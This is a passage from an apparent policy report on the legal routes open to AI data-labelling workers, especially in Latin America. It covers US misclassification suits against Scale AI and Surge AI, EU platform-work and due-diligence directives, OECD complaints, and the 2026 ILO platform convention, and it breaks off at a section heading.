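### The suits against Scale AI and Surge AI

Data workers in the United States have had more success. In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former Scale AI worker, filed a class action in San Francisco against the company, the staffing firm HireArt and senior executives. He alleged that Scale had classified its workers as self-employed while controlling them closely enough to make them employees. Scale disputed this. After mediation, it agreed to pay US$12.5 million without admitting liability, according to King & Siegel.

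The San Francisco court has given the settlement preliminary approval, which normally comes before workers receive notice and can object. The fund covers people who worked for Scale or its affiliate Smart Ecosystem, or through HireArt, while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026. Individual payments may be modest. If lawyers took a third of the money and 20,000 people shared the rest equally, each would get about US$417.

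California's test for employment status helps explain why Scale settled, because a company that sells labelled data could hardly prove that labelling was outside its usual business. But a settlement does not bind other courts, and King & Siegel, which represents workers in such cases, has an interest in presenting this one as a sign of how later cases will go.

Two more suits followed within weeks of McKinney's. One alleged that Outlier workers had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate psychological support. Clarkson Law Firm, which represents another Scale worker, also seeks pay for time spent on training and learning about projects, along with overtime and statutory penalties.

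Chloe Agape's case shows that a worker's status may have little to do with the work. Scale took Agape on as a contractor in November 2023, moved her to an hourly job in March 2024 and gave her a salary that June. Agape says she did similar work throughout. She sued in San Francisco on 9 May 2025, and Gazetteer SF, a local news site, reports that the US Department of Labor dropped its own investigation of Scale the same day. A company's home government may choose not to act against it even when it has all the powers it needs.

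Surge AI faced a similar claim eleven days later. The suit alleges that the company misclassified annotators who worked on projects for clients including Meta and OpenAI, and denied them the minimum wage, overtime and breaks, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Clarkson Law Firm, which represents the workers, alleges in *Clarkson Represents Surge AI Workers in Labor Law Class Action* that the misclassification was deliberate. No settlement or judgment appears to be public.

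### The same task in Fresno and Bogotá

Suppose a Californian platform pays a worker in Fresno, California, and another in Bogotá US$5 an hour to rate the same chatbot's replies, and each works ten hours in 2026 and receives US$50.

| | Fresno | Bogotá |
|---|---|---|
| Federal minimum wage | US$7.25 an hour, if she is an employee | None, because her workplace is abroad |
| California minimum wage | US$16.90 an hour | None while she works in Colombia |
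| Employment status | The company must prove that she is self-employed | Colombian law also presumes employment from personal service, but a court must first apply it to the company |
| Shortfall for the ten hours | US$119, and usually the same again in damages | Nothing under US law |
| Scale AI settlement | Covers her if she worked for Scale in the state during the set period | Does not cover her |
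| Public body that can help | California's labour commissioner, free of charge | Colombia's labour ministry, which has no power in California |
| Agreed pay that never arrives | Wage claim or contract claim | Contract claim |

The worker in Fresno could ask for US$238. But Outlier's current terms require US workers to arbitrate individually, so a future class action may be harder to bring than McKinney's.

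A contract under California law may not give the worker in Bogotá the protection of California's wage rules. In a 2014 case about Lyft drivers in other states, Lyft's terms chose California law, but a federal judge held that a contract could not extend the state's wage statutes to work done elsewhere. If she worked in San Francisco for a full week, she would have a much better claim, because California's Supreme Court has applied the state's overtime rules to visiting employees of a Californian company.

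A data worker in Bogotá can still sue a California-based platform in California over money it promised her. US courts are open to foreigners, and the company cannot dispute the jurisdiction of a court in its home state. She could also ask the Californian judge to apply Colombian labour law to work done in Bogotá, so she would not need to have a Colombian judgment recognised in California.

The platform would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a US court decline a case when another country's court is clearly more suitable. The contracts, the company's managers and its software are in California, which weighs against dismissal. US courts that do dismiss often require the company to accept the foreign court's authority. In that case, the worker would lose time but could sue in Bogotá without the company disputing the court's authority.

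### Forced labour and human-rights claims

Federal trafficking law applies more widely abroad than federal wage law. Victims of forced labour can sue the person responsible and anyone who knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that they knew, or should have known, used forced labour. US courts can also hear cases of forced labour committed abroad if the accused is American or is in the United States, but judges disagree about whether this includes civil suits.

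*Doe v. Apple*, which the federal appeals court in Washington decided in March 2024, limits what this law can do about supply chains. Former child miners in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and relatives of miners sued Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla, whose products contain cobalt. The court accepted that the claimants had a real injury to sue over but dismissed the case. It held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain was not taking part in a venture with the people who ran the mines.

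An AI developer that ordered labels from an independent platform would make the same defence. The defence would be weaker if the developer wrote the instructions, chose the countries and owned part of the vendor, because it would look less like an ordinary customer. But a worker would first have to prove forced labour, and low pay isn't enough. Under the statute, serious financial harm is coercion if it would compel a reasonable person in the same position to keep working. A platform might meet that test if it held back months of wages to make someone finish a project, but not if it rejected US$60 of labels and let the worker leave.

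The Supreme Court has narrowed the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which once looked like a broader route for workers abroad. The statute gives federal courts jurisdiction when a foreigner sues over a wrong "committed in violation of the law of nations". From 1980 onwards lawyers used it against torturers and later against companies. In 2013 the Court barred claims over conduct abroad, and in 2018 it barred suits against foreign companies. In 2021 it ruled for Nestlé because general corporate decisions made in the United States were not enough to support a claim about abuses elsewhere.

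On 23 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled out almost all remaining claims under the Alien Tort Statute in *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). Followers of Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese government persecutes, alleged that Cisco had built surveillance technology that helped the authorities find them. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six of the nine justices, held that courts may not create any new claims under the statute. She argued that only Congress can create a right to sue and that such cases risk harming foreign relations. The Court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not let victims sue those who only helped the torturer.

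The law firm Jenner & Block writes in *Supreme Court Further Limits Liability Under the ATS and TVPA* that three historically recognised claims survive, for piracy, attacks on ambassadors and violations of safe conduct (a state's promise of safe passage). Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the ruling all but removes the chance to sue US companies over complicity in crimes such as torture and forced labour, according to *Cisco Systems v. Doe* in the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review.

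Most data workers lose little from the ruling, because underpayment never counted as a violation of the law of nations. The Court's concern about foreign relations also has little bearing on wage claims. A judge in the Cisco case would have had to decide whether the Chinese state had broken international law, but a judge hearing a Colombian's wage claim against a Californian company would only have to examine the company's conduct. Under the ruling, only Congress can create such a claim.

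### The Platform Work Directive

European lawmakers have dealt with data work much more directly. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, covers paid work organised through a platform, whether online or in a particular place. It applies only to platforms that use software to monitor workers or to make or support decisions about them, as labelling sites that score their workers do. Unlike the laws of Mexico, Uruguay and Colombia, it plainly covers someone who labels photographs at home.

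The EU's Platform Work Directive protects workers only inside the Union. Article 1(3) applies it to companies that organise "platform work performed in the Union, irrespective of their place of establishment". A labeller in Milan therefore has rights under the directive against a US platform, while a student in Medellín has none against Toloka, which is Dutch. According to legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that publishes law firms' articles, the directive covers remote microtasks only if workers do them in the EU. Uruguay's law on couriers and drivers has the same kind of territorial limit.

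Under the directive, a covered worker is presumed to be an employee if the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform must prove otherwise. National law decides which facts count. The presumption does not automatically extend to tax, criminal or social security cases, and for contracts that began before 2 December 2026 it covers only the period from that date. Authorities that suspect misclassification must act themselves, so the worker does not have to start every case.

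Workers hired through an intermediary must have the same protection as those hired directly, and states must make the companies jointly liable where appropriate. This rule would help people like the voice-assistant worker in France, whose subcontracting chain ran through Spain and Italy.

The rules on algorithms protect the self-employed too. Platforms must explain which data their systems use and how that data affects decisions. They may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or try to predict whether someone will join a union. Only a human may close or suspend an account.

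If the student moved to Milan and software helped to reject her US$60 worth of labels, the platform would have to give her written reasons by the day the decision took effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform would have to correct it or compensate her. These rules might not cover a rejection made by a client's employee without software.

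Two of the directive's less noticed rules suit data work especially well. Platforms must give workers a way to contact one another privately, which would help people who have never met a colleague. Courts must also be able to order disclosure of relevant evidence, including confidential material, so a platform could not withhold task instructions from a judge just because they are confidential.

A directive requires member states to put certain rules into their own laws, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has done so. Only four of the 27 member states, Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, met the deadline of 2 December 2026, as Haász (2026) reports in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. The Netherlands, where Toloka is based, missed it. Malta and Cyprus already had rules on the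 status of platform workers, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive.

EU states may not delay the gig work directive for much longer. The day before the deadline, three states had implemented it, about half of the others were debating legislation, and eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). The report also notes that the EU's Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for adopting a directive on whistle-blowers late. The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (The Brussels Times, 2026). Unions say some countries plan to weaken existing labour law as they adopt the directive,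 according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026).

### Suing a European platform in its home court

The student in Medellín can sue Toloka in Amsterdam even though the directive does not cover her. Under Brussels I, the EU regulation on jurisdiction, a claimant of any nationality or residence can sue a company in the member state where it is based. The Court of Justice ruled in 2005 that courts may not decline such a case because a court outside the Union would be more convenient. A European platform therefore cannot use that argument, which a Californian platform would probably try first.

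The Amsterdam judge would determine which law applies under another regulation, Rome I, which lets the parties to a contract choose its law. Toloka's terms specify Dutch law. If the student is an employee, that choice cannot deprive her of the protection of mandatory rules in the country where she habitually works. The judge could therefore apply Dutch law in general, but Colombian rules on matters such as minimum pay where these protect her better. The choice of Dutch law would not necessarily entitle her to the Dutch minimum wage, since a wage statute may cover only work connected with the Netherlands.

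Toloka's choice of Dutch law could also work against it. The Dutch Civil Code presumes an employment contract when someone has worked for another party for pay every week, or at least 20 hours a month, for three consecutive months. Under Rome I, the law that governs a contract also supplies its legal presumptions. A labeller who worked regularly could therefore argue that Dutch law presumes she is Toloka's employee, without relying on the new directive. Toloka could rebut this with evidence that she chose her own hours and refused tasks. If it succeeded, she would have only an ordinary claim under Dutch contract law.

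Workers do not need a lawyer in the local division of the Dutch courts that hears employment disputes and small claims, but a worker in Latin America would have to conduct the case in Dutch and from abroad. Dutch law also allows a foundation to claim damages for a group, and Toloka's ban on group claims applies only in the United States. The foundation would have to show that the case is sufficiently connected to the Netherlands, and a Dutch defendant is not enough by itself. Group members abroad would normally have to opt in.

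The student can use her data protection rights without a lawsuit. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers the activities of companies established in the Union, wherever the people whose data they process live. She can ask Toloka for her personal data, which should include records of her tasks and ratings, and can contest some decisions that software made alone. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to give drivers, some of them in the UK, more information about automated decisions, and Simet and Bacciarelli report that in August 2026 Dutch regulators fined the company €825 million for dismissing drivers automatically. Using these rights would not recover her US$60, but it could give her the evidence that the platform's rules prevent her from keeping.

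### Whether home states should extend their labour law

The best reason to extend home-country law abroad is that it reaches the company that controls the work. The United States could amend section 213(f) so that an American platform owed its raters in Bogotá a minimum wage, and it already has the agencies and courts to enforce one. A few legislatures could reach a large share of the industry. Lee and Chen note in *Governing Global Gig Platforms in the Age of AI* that many leading US platform companies, including Uber and the freelance site Upwork, are registered in Delaware.

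A US or European law that covered workers abroad would be harder to escape than a law in the workers' own country. A US pay floor, for example, would still apply if an American platform moved its tasks from Chile to Colombia. Clients could avoid it by switching to a platform based elsewhere, unless it also bound the developer that ordered the work, since moving an AI laboratory abroad is much harder than changing suppliers.

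The strongest objection is that the standard would be too high. California's minimum wage is more than six times the ILO's median for web-based workers in Latin America, and the federal minimum is nearly three times. Many tasks would not be worth buying at those wages, and the workers who lost them would have had no vote on the law. American workers who compete with foreign raters would gain, so legislators could support the measure out of protectionism while describing it as solidarity. Colombia might also object to another country setting wages in Bogotá.

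Mushro reports that recordings of Spanish from Spain can pay over three times as much as recordings from Latin America, because customers prefer the European variety. This suggests that clients don't choose on price alone, but also that equal rates would hurt Latin Americans whenever a client sees their work as the cheaper substitute.

Lee and Chen hope the change will come without extraterritorial laws. They see the EU's rules as the start of a global shift towards protecting platform workers. A platform that builds an appeals system for workers in Milan could offer it to those in Medellín at little extra cost. Higher pay is less likely to spread, since a platform would save nothing by paying everyone the same.

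A home state could instead enforce the host state's standard. US law might require American platforms to pay at least the minimum wage where the worker lives, whatever her employment status, and let her claim it in California. A rater in Santiago would be entitled to about US$3.20 an hour instead of US$16.90. This would answer the charge that one country was imposing its wages on another. Latin American workers would still cost less than Californians, although some poorly paid tasks would disappear. Enforcement would be weak, because the rater would depend on an American lawyer taking a small case or on the Labor Department, which dropped its investigation of Scale even though the workers in that case were in the United States.

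## Supply-chain duties on the companies that buy data work

A buyer's home state may not want to set wages in Bogotá, but it can regulate the buyer. A due diligence duty legally requires a company to find, prevent and remedy harm in its own operations and supply chain. Labour law usually requires a worker to show that she is an employee and name her employer, whereas a due diligence law requires the buyer to look into the conditions behind what it buys, wherever the worker lives and whatever her contract calls her. An AI developer that signed a contract only with a platform would then have duties concerning workers it has never dealt with.

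The EU's main law on supply-chain duties is the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, which lawmakers cut back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. The amended text, the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1760 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), lists the rights that companies must consider, including union rights, safe working conditions, a living wage for employees and "an adequate living income for self-employed workers". A platform therefore cannot take its workers out of the directive by calling them independent contractors. The living-income standard is harder to apply to someone who labels images for an hour after work, because people don't expect an hour's pay to cover their living costs.

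The directive requires companies to take appropriate measures, not to guarantee a particular result. A company that takes those measures and still misses a case of unpaid work has complied, and the worker may get nothing.

### What a buyer would have to do

Suppose a large European carmaker hired a US platform to outline the pedestrians in 50,000 street photographs, and the platform passed some of the photographs to the worker in Recife.

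The carmaker would start by mapping its business to find the general areas where harm is most likely and most severe. At this stage it uses only information it can reasonably obtain, which normally rules out questioning suppliers. The map has to include direct and indirect business partners that help make a product or provide a service, and the directive expressly mentions the product's development. Labelling data to teach a car to recognise pedestrians seems to fit that description, so the duty should extend past the platform to any subcontractor it uses.

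Next, the carmaker assesses the riskiest areas in depth. Weak law enforcement in the worker's country and suppliers too small for the directive to cover are both risk factors, and much Latin American data work has both. But a carmaker also buys cobalt, steel and leather, and it is allowed to deal with the most severe and likely harms first. A rejected batch of labels would rank well below a collapsed mine, and the carmaker faces no penalty just for leaving a less significant harm until later. Data work should rank much higher for an AI developer, although developers also buy chips and data centres.

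The carmaker may question a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the information elsewhere. Most labelling platforms would fall below that threshold because they do not count their workers as employees. But usually only the platform knows what it paid, so the carmaker could justify asking. The platform may protect its trade secrets, but it cannot use them to withhold its subcontractors' identities when the carmaker needs to know them.

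To prevent harm, the carmaker would seek a contractual promise from the platform and check whether the platform keeps it. Where relevant, it must also change its own purchasing practices, which could mean a bigger budget or a later deadline. As a last resort, it must stop placing new orders with the platform and, if the law governing their contract allows, suspend the work. Before suspending, it must consider whether suspension would cause manifestly worse harm than continuing. This requirement gives some protection to workers who depend on the income, but it does not apply when a client leaves for ordinary commercial reasons.

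The carmaker must remedy only harm that it caused, alone or jointly with others. If the platform alone was at fault, any payment from the carmaker is voluntary. A client that rejected the Medellín student's US$60 worth of labels and then used them would have helped to cause her loss. A client that only set a low budget has a better defence, and much of the directive's value to data workers depends on whether authorities accept that defence.

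Finally, the carmaker reports each year on what it found and did. These reports would help researchers a little, since they now depend on leaks and interviews to learn which companies buy data work.

Workers can also start the process themselves. The woman in Recife, or a union representing her, could complain to the carmaker, which would have to protect her identity and give reasons for its answer. If the complaint is well founded, the carmaker must treat the harm as one it has identified. She could also report the carmaker to a supervisory authority in any EU country. The authority must assess her concern and can order a remedy. Neither step requires a lawyer, which is an advantage over suing for US$240, but both depend on her knowing that the carmaker was the client.

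### What the 2026 amendments removed

The amendments raised the directive's thresholds for EU companies from 1,000 employees and €450 million in worldwide turnover to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion. A company from outside the EU is covered if its turnover inside the EU exceeds €1.5 billion, however many employees it has. Both kinds of company must exceed their thresholds for two consecutive years, and lower turnover thresholds apply to some franchise and licensing businesses. The amendments cut the number of covered companies by about 70%, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which cites a count by the Dutch research organisation SOMO. SOMO found 2,907 companies still covered, in 1,447 corporate groups, a third of them with headquarters outside the EU.

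Lawmakers also removed the common EU rules on when a company must compensate its victims, so each member state now decides this under its own law. If a national court holds a company liable for neglecting its duties, the victim has a right to full compensation but not to punitive damages. Under the procedural rules that remain, victims have at least five years to sue, costs must not be prohibitive, and courts can order a company to disclose evidence, including confidential material.

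Two other deletions matter more to workers abroad. Member states no longer have to let unions and other organisations sue on victims' behalf, although they may. They also no longer have to make their liability rules overriding mandatory rules. EU courts normally decide claims outside a contract under the law of the country where the damage occurred. A judge in Munich might therefore decide the Recife worker's claim under Brazilian law, which has no equivalent of the directive, unless Germany chose to give its own rules priority. The European Union justified the change as leaving more to member states.

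Member states must pass their national laws by 26 July 2028 and apply them from 26 July 2029. The reporting duty covers financial years that start in 2030 or later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover.

### Which AI companies it would cover

Published figures settle the matter for some companies and leave others close to the line.

| Company | Home country | Size | Would the directive apply? |
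|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (Google) | United States | About US$102 billion in revenue from Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Meta | United States | About US$38 billion in revenue from Europe in 2024 | Almost certainly |
| Teleperformance | France | About €10 billion in worldwide revenue in 2024; 330,000 employees in 2021 | Yes |
| Scale AI | United States | Reportedly about US$870 million in worldwide revenue in 2024 | Not at that size |
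| Appen | Australia | About US$235 million in worldwide revenue in 2024 | No |
| Mistral | France | Fewer than 1,000 employees in 2025 | Not at that size |

For American developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, coverage depends on revenue in the Union. A developer with €30 billion in worldwide revenue would be covered if slightly more than 5% of it came from there. A European developer has to exceed both the revenue and staff thresholds, so Mistral could sell billions of euros' worth of AI and not be covered if its staff were small.

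Most of the specialist vendors are too small for the directive to cover, including Toloka unless it has more than 5,000 employees. That is possible because the directive counts people in non-standard jobs if they meet the EU Court of Justice's definition of a worker. If a platform's contractors were ruled to be misclassified, its headcount could rise sharply, but it would still have to meet the turnover threshold.

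The duty can still reach small vendors through large customers. Meta, which owns 49% of Scale AI, would have to consider conditions there because it buys labelling from the company. Most start-ups would have no such duty, nor would Chinese or Russian clients with few sales in Europe.

### French and German experience

France adopted a general due diligence law in 2017. French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France, or 10,000 worldwide, must publish and carry out a "vigilance plan" that covers their subsidiaries and established suppliers. Anyone with a legitimate interest can serve formal notice on a company that falls short and, after three months, ask a court to order it to comply.

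Teleperformance, the outsourcing company whose TikTok moderators prompted Colombia's labour inquiry, was an early target. In July 2019 the French legal organisation Sherpa and UNI Global Union gave it formal notice, seeking a stronger plan that involved unions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *France* (2019). UNI Global Union's *Report raises red flags about Telepeformance’s compliance* says the company's two main failings were that it had no working channel for reporting abuses and had not discussed one with representative unions. Two thirds of its 300,000 workers were in countries with systematic labour violations, and Mexico and Colombia were among its largest labour markets.

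Teleperformance replied that it would publish an improved plan that September, and no court ruled on the notice. Its plans became more detailed. The *2022 Vigilance Plan* (2023), for example, has a chapter on reducing risks in four key countries, including Colombia. However, a plan written by the company cannot show whether conditions on the call-centre floor improved.

*Exploring the Local Meaning of Due Diligence Legislation* (Straesser, 2023), a master's thesis based largely on interviews with former employees in Colombia, provides the best evidence from the workers' side. The notice concentrated on wages and union rights. Most interviewees agreed with those complaints but were more troubled by relentless targets and the effect on their mental health. One did not think anything done in France could make much difference, because the company had to follow Colombian law. Straesser acknowledges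 that the sample was skewed, and the interviewees were mostly call-centre agents, so the study provides little direct evidence about moderators or labellers.

Straesser also found that the French law did not cover Teleperformance's clients unless they were French too, even though the clients helped determine working conditions. The EU directive improves on this, because TikTok's European business is large enough that its parent company would very probably have duties of its own towards the moderators in Bogotá.

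No public body enforces the French law, so unions and charities have to do it. One of these, Sherpa, has few staff and chooses cases that might set an example for others. Straesser counted sixteen cases by 2023, all with a French or European organisation among the claimants, and only one had produced a judgment. In December 2023 a Paris court ordered the postal company La Poste to improve its plan, in a case about undocumented workers at subcontractors, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in 2025. The order required a better risk map and better supplier checks, among other things, but did not award the workers money.

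Germany relies on a public authority instead. Its supply-chain law has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. They must routinely check their direct suppliers, but must look further down the chain only when they have concrete indications of abuse. If a German carmaker bought labels through a software firm, which bought them from a platform, the routine checks would not cover the worker in Recife.

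The lorry drivers who used this law in 2023 to recover their wages had stopped at a motorway service area near Darmstadt with lorries containing goods that customers wanted. Data workers lack this advantage because they upload their finished work before they find out that they won't be paid for it.

Both national laws may become narrower, because the amended directive lets member states adjust existing due diligence laws, particularly their scope, to match it. Germany's threshold could rise from 1,000 employees to 5,000. Its cabinet had already proposed in September 2025 to end the reporting duty and limit fines to serious breaches.

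### A complaint under the OECD Guidelines

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, publishes guidelines on responsible conduct for multinational companies. They are not binding, but each participating government runs a national contact point that receives complaints and offers mediation. The guidelines set no minimum turnover, so a worker could complain about a labelling platform of any size.

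In April 2020, UNI and four French union federations complained about Teleperformance's response to Covid-19 and its treatment of unions in ten countries, including Colombia and Mexico. According to UNI's account in the French National Contact Point's *Specific Instance "Teleperformance in France and the World"* (2021), a new union in Bogotá, Sinditecc, asked for recognition on 25 March 2020. Of its 46 founders, 43 were from the company. Four workers who feared catching the virus at work organised a stoppage the next day and lost their jobs. The company also suspended two of the union's officials and did not renew their contracts. UNI wanted all six reinstated.

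Teleperformance denied that any of this was anti-union. It said the stoppage was unjustified, the two officials' project had ended when a client left, and it had paid them to the end of their contracts. It also argued that union protection did not apply to the officials because the company had not recognised the union. On that reasoning, an employer could remove a union's founders before the union had any protection.

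The two sides met once to discuss mediation. UNI then sent a draft settlement, and Teleperformance refused to continue direct talks. In its final statement, the contact point found that the company's pandemic policy broadly met the guidelines, and recommended that it do more to respect freedom of association. Two French union confederations that sit on the contact point did not support the statement. The contact point could not order anyone to reinstate the Colombians.

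The procedure did bring some changes in Asia, where employee representatives joined health and safety committees in India and the Philippines. Teleperformance's *The OECD National Contact Point for France brings an end to proceedings* presents the closure of the case as approval of its conduct. UNI Global Union was not satisfied. Its critical report, *Un lieu où il ne fait pas bon travailler*, draws on interviews with representatives of 12 unions in 11 countries, including Brazil, Colombia and El Salvador.

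Data workers could file a similar complaint more easily than they could get the same result. The OECD's database entry, *UNI Global Union and 4 French Trade Union federations & Teleperformance*, shows that contact points in Colombia, Mexico and the United States, among others, assisted the French one. A Colombian labeller could therefore take a complaint about a Californian platform to the Colombian contact point first, without paying for a lawyer, but the platform could decline to take part.

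### A ban on products made with forced labour

From 14 December 2027, the EU's Forced Labour Regulation will ban products made with forced labour from the EU market, wherever they come from and whatever the size of the company selling them. It covers items that companies extract, harvest, produce or manufacture. Authorities can order sellers to withdraw the goods, and customs officers can stop them at the border.

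The regulation would probably not apply to a chatbot subscription, which is a service, but a car or a robot vacuum cleaner is plainly a product. If a supplier had forced people to label the images that trained its software, a regulator could make the untested argument that the labelling was part of the product's manufacture. The manufacturer would answer that lawmakers were thinking of cotton and minerals, and that the same labels might be used for many products.

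The regulation would rarely help data workers in Latin America anyway, because it relies on the ILO's definition of forced labour, which low pay and rejected batches of labels do not meet. Import bans also work by stopping shipments, as LeBaron describes, so they would not stop labelled photographs sent as digital files.

### Ratings, sourcing guidelines and union agreements

Voluntary schemes could take effect sooner than any of these laws. Fairwork scores platforms out of ten on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. A low score does a platform no harm unless clients or workers act on it, and workers with few alternatives can seldom risk doing so. Fairwork has also developed principles for AI and a certification scheme for supply chains, which put pressure on buyers.

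Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include large developers, published guidelines in 2022 for companies that buy data work. It advises these companies to pay at least a local living wage, test tasks before launching them, write clear instructions and give workers a way to ask questions. The measures are sensible and mostly cheap, and a developer can adopt them for workers it does not employ, but no outsider can make it do so, and a worker who receives less has no claim under the guidelines.

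Union agreements go further because a union can hold the company to them. Teleperformance signed a worldwide agreement with UNI in December 2022 and a Colombian one in April 2023. An earlier attempt at a similar agreement, which would have opened local talks in Colombia and four European countries, failed in 2019, a few months after the French notice. The OECD complaint, press reports about TikTok's moderators, the Colombian inquiry and a sharp fall in the company's share price all came between that failure and the 2022 agreement.

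Straesser does not claim that the French notice caused the agreements, and the timing suggests that it was not enough on its own. The first agreement came more than three years after the notice but only about two months after the press reports. The notice may still have helped by giving UNI a legal argument and a public record to build on. The Colombian ministry preferred a settlement to a sanction. One of its officials told Straesser that Teleperformance had "committed errors, sometimes serious ones" but was willing to improve.

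An agreement like this needs an employer with a stable workforce and something to lose, which rules out most open platforms. The EU directive could encourage platforms' customers to support collective arrangements, because it allows companies to run their complaints procedure through a global agreement with unions. A large developer could join a global agreement that covered workers at all its vendors.

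### What businesses and critics say

Businesses' first objection is the cost. In its reasons for the amendments, the European Union cites a report on European competitiveness that called the due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Large companies tend to pass the burden on by sending long questionnaires to small suppliers, so the amendments restrict such requests. The European Commission lists the costs of running the process and the costs of preventing or ending harm. The second can be much larger, since a buyer that finds underpaid labellers may have to pay more for every label.

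The objection that buyers cannot feasibly check their supply chains is stronger in data work than in most industries. A buyer cannot inspect 5,000 flats the way it would a factory, and some workers use other people's accounts. The platform's payment records partly make up for this, and a developer that can check the quality of labels from thousands of strangers should be able to check whether they were paid. Bot Populi's *Restructuring the platform economy* reports that African content moderators and a public interest organisation have mapped some of the supply chain themselves, using European privacy law to trace data from the EU to outsourcing firms in Africa.

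Businesses are also more divided over due diligence than the lobbying suggests. According to the European Commission, 70% of the businesses that answered its public consultation wanted EU action on the issue. A company that already checks its suppliers has an interest in making competitors do the same. The respondents chose to take part, so the figure does not represent all companies, and they did not necessarily support the law that followed.

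Critics argue that companies will produce reports and workers will see little change. LeBaron finds only thin evidence that transparency and due diligence laws have improved working conditions or reduced forced labour, and notes that some scholars think these laws push responsibility down to suppliers who are less able to fix the problem. The same could happen under the directive, because a buyer can get a contractual promise from a platform and hire an outside firm to verify it. Crane and colleagues found that British auditors missed workers who were not on the farmer's books, and auditors would just as easily miss a worker on a borrowed account.

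The directive has some safeguards against empty compliance. Verifiers must be free of conflicts of interest, and a company that uses them can still be liable. Companies must also consider their own purchasing practices, which few auditors examine. But when the harm comes from a low price per task, the buyer must judge whether its own budget is too low, and an authority in Europe will have to decide whether that judgment is right.

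Casilli, the sociologist, told Spain's Expert Committee on Democracy at Work that neither the directive nor voluntary standards would be enough alone. He also described a disclosure initiative that would require companies to publish how many AI workers they use, what they do and under what conditions. Those disclosures would answer the Recife worker's most basic question, whom she is working for.

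An EU member state could go further on its own. The amended directive prevents governments from adding to the core due diligence steps in general, or for a whole industry, but permits narrower rules on specific products, services or situations. The Netherlands or Spain could require a company that uses data labels in its products to show that the people who made the labels were paid. The rule would cover start-ups as well as Meta, and companies would comply by producing payment records instead of an annual report.

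## What the 2026 ILO convention says about cross-border work

Home states and host states each control only part of the chain between an AI developer and a data worker, so a treaty between them is an obvious remedy. On 12 June 2026 the International Labour Conference, the ILO's annual assembly, adopted the first global treaty on platform work, the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193). It covers people who label data at home as well as couriers and drivers. But it binds only the states that ratify it, and its rule on which country's law applies is weaker than the one in an earlier draft.

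### How governments voted

The conference adopted the convention by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) and most other accounts. Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives 38 abstentions and describes the eight votes against as eight countries. However, each ILO member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, who vote separately. The governments of the United States and New Zealand, which both opposed the convention, could account for four of the eight votes against.

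The US vote matters most for data workers because many of the companies that buy and sell their work are American. Dawn's *UN labour organisation adopts first treaty to protect gig workers* reports that the US delegate, Lorenzo Riboni, said Washington did not support a prescriptive, binding convention for fast-changing parts of the economy. China, Japan, Germany and France voted in favour, while Britain and India abstained.

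Mexico voted for the convention, while Argentina and Chile abstained, according to The Online Citizen's *ILO adopts landmark convention on decent work in the platform economy* (2026). A year earlier, Gilberto Carvalho, an official in Brazil's labour ministry, told Brasil de Fato (2025) that Brazil had allied with Uruguay, Chile, Mexico and Colombia to secure a binding convention, when employers in some large countries wanted only a non-binding recommendation. Chile changed government in March 2026, which may explain why it abstained on a convention it had backed. The main press accounts do not give the votes of Brazil, Colombia and Uruguay, though a vote against would have been a surprising reversal for any of them.

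### Which companies and workers it covers

Article 1 of the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) defines a digital labour platform as a company that uses digital technology and automated decision-making to organise or facilitate paid work at a client's request. The work may be online or in a particular place. A platform worker is anyone who does such work, whatever their employment status. The student in Medellín who labels images for Toloka meets this definition if software helps to assign or check her tasks.

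The condition about automated decisions makes it unclear whether the convention covers some data work. A vendor whose staff choose the workers and check their output by hand could argue that it is not a platform. Websites that only publish job advertisements fall outside the definition of a platform, according to the labour law professor Valerio De Stefano in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026).

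Article 1 also defines intermediaries as companies, or individuals where national law allows, that make a platform worker's labour available. They may do so under contracts with both the platform and the worker, or as part of a subcontracting chain between them. The Spanish recruiter and the Italian manager of the voice-assistant worker in France would fit this definition. A European who opens an Outlier account and gives it to someone in Kenya for a share of the pay arguably would too.

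The convention mentions the AI developer only as the "recipient or requestor" of the service and gives it no duties. This is the convention's largest omission for data workers. In 2019 the ILO's Global Commission on the Future of Work had recommended an international system that would require platforms "(and their clients)" to respect minimum rights.

The only way a government could try to ratify the convention without covering online work is through Article 2, which lets it exclude "limited categories" of platforms or workers if including them would raise special and substantial problems. The government must first consult employers and workers, and it must explain the exclusion in its first report to the ILO. Mexico could try this to keep the physical-presence rule in its platform law. It would have to argue that all online platform workers are a limited category, which is hard to defend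 if they outnumber couriers and drivers.

### How Article 19 became weaker

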